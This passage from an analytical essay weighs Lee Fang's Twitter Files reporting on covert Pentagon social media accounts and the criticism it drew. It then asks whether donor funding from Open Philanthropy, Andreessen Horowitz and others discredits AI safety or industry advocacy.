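Outside evidence supports the central facts. In August 2022, Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory described a covert network that had promoted pro-Western messages in the Middle East and Central Asia. Their data came from Twitter and Meta, which had removed the accounts. The researchers did not definitively tie the network to Central Command. Fang found that one account, which they had said probably used a computer-generated face, was on the military's 2017 list. Archived copies of the account's profile, which don't depend on Twitter's files, showed that it had once disclosed its link to Central Command.

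The military did not confirm the details and referred The Intercept to earlier Pentagon comments about a review of its information operations. According to Lawfare, that review began after the researchers' report, and the accounts had attracted almost no audience. Fang showed that the operation existed and that Twitter had protected parts of it, but the operation doesn't seem to have persuaded many people.

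Masnick, who had been scathing about the Homeland Security article, thought Fang had found real government misconduct this time. But in Techdirt's *Finally! An Interesting Twitter Files That Appears To Reveal Sketchy Government Behavior*, he objected to the claim that Twitter had "aided" a covert campaign. He argued that the accounts were openly American when Twitter exempted them, and that the company's failure was having no rule for removing the exemption when the accounts' descriptions changed.

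Later emails are a partial answer to him. By 2020 senior people at Twitter were discussing the Pentagon's hidden accounts, and the company's deputy general counsel remarked on the military's "poor tradecraft" in setting them up. Many of the accounts stayed online for at least another year. But a Twitter executive also warned a Pentagon lawyer that some accounts might break the company's rules. The emails are strong evidence that Twitter tolerated covert accounts after 2020, but weaker evidence that it meant to help a covert campaign in 2017.

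Critics of the Twitter Files also worried about how the writers got their material. For three days, Fang requested searches and a lawyer working for Twitter ran them, so he acknowledged that the results might be incomplete. He said that he had agreed to no conditions and that Twitter had no input on his story, according to Mediaite's *‘I Agreed to Nothing’*. Bari Weiss, another of the writers, described one condition on her work, that her findings appear first on Twitter, Fox News reported. The Federal Trade Commission, which oversees Twitter's privacy practices, asked the company what access it had given each journalist, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker.

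*When Matt Taibbi Met Mike Benz*, by former Stanford observatory researcher Renée DiResta, accuses the Twitter Files writers of building their stories around cherry-picked excerpts. DiResta was writing mainly about Taibbi, and she has a stake in the matter because the Twitter Files writers had attacked work like hers. Still, her concern applies to anyone who saw the files through a company lawyer. Musk had said he wanted to expose "anything bad" that Twitter had done, so he had little reason to volunteer emails that made the old management look better. Missing emails could change the explanation of why Twitter acted as it did, or show that it treated other governments' accounts the same way, but they would not change the fact that Twitter received the 2017 request.

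### Newsletter articles since 2023

When Fang republished the Twitter story in his newsletter, he kept "aided" in the headline, and his new introduction did not mention Masnick's objection. Apart from that republication, these disputes concern his work for ThinkProgress and The Intercept, so they are an imperfect guide to what he has written independently since 2023.

An absence of corrections or lawsuits would not prove that the reporting is accurate. Fewer people can challenge an article when part of it is behind a paywall, and a company may ignore a damaging story rather than draw attention to it. The silence of O'Brien's firm about the trade group's payments, for instance, is neither an admission nor a denial. The newsletter articles that are safest to rely on are those with public evidence, like the tax disclosures in the O'Brien story, because readers can check it themselves.

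### Does funding discredit AI safety advocacy?

The argument over who funds AI safety advocacy depends on the same four claims. Critics such as David Sacks say that a few rich donors manufactured public alarm about AI. Defenders reply that an argument isn't wrong just because a donor agrees with it.

The payments are real, but the donors very likely chose people who already agreed with them. Open Philanthropy, a large donor, is open about its views. Its November 2025 newsletter promoted essays by its leaders on why it funds work both to reduce AI's risks and to harness its benefits, and on why AI safety needs more philanthropy (Open Philanthropy, 2025). A funder with these views will naturally back people who were already worried about AI, so a list of worried grantees is poor evidence that money changed their minds.

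"Manufactured" implies that the funding influenced the public, if not the grantees. To support that claim, critics would need something like a comparison between places or groups the funded campaigns reached and similar ones they didn't. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy and posts as lukeprog, has argued that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks came from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years, not from "splashy public communications". If he is right, that is some evidence against a campaign to frighten the public. It is less reassuring to anyone worried about influence over officials, since a reporter like Fang would want to examine quiet policy work.

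The defenders' reply is correct, but it only addresses the claim that the advocates are wrong about AI. Donors can shape a debate without changing anyone's mind, by paying for full-time staff to promote some views and not others. A legislator who hears from ten funded experts on one side and one unpaid expert on the other may get a lopsided picture even if all eleven are sincere.

The same standard applies to industry-funded groups. Federal filings show that Andreessen Horowitz gave money to Leading the Future, but many of the candidates the group backs were probably friendly to the AI industry before it backed them. To show that the money changed their votes, a reporter would have to compare those votes with their earlier records, or with the votes of similar politicians who got no money. The filings also contain no evidence about whether light regulation is wise. Model Republic's report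 on influencers would be stronger evidence of influence, if its inferences are right, because the influencers were paid specifically for the posts.

A group's financial interests do affect how much trust it has earned. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and could profit from lighter rules, while Anthropic, which funds the other side, could benefit from rules that its competitors find harder to meet. Those are good reasons to check either side's claims about AI more carefully, but checking them requires looking at the evidence about AI.
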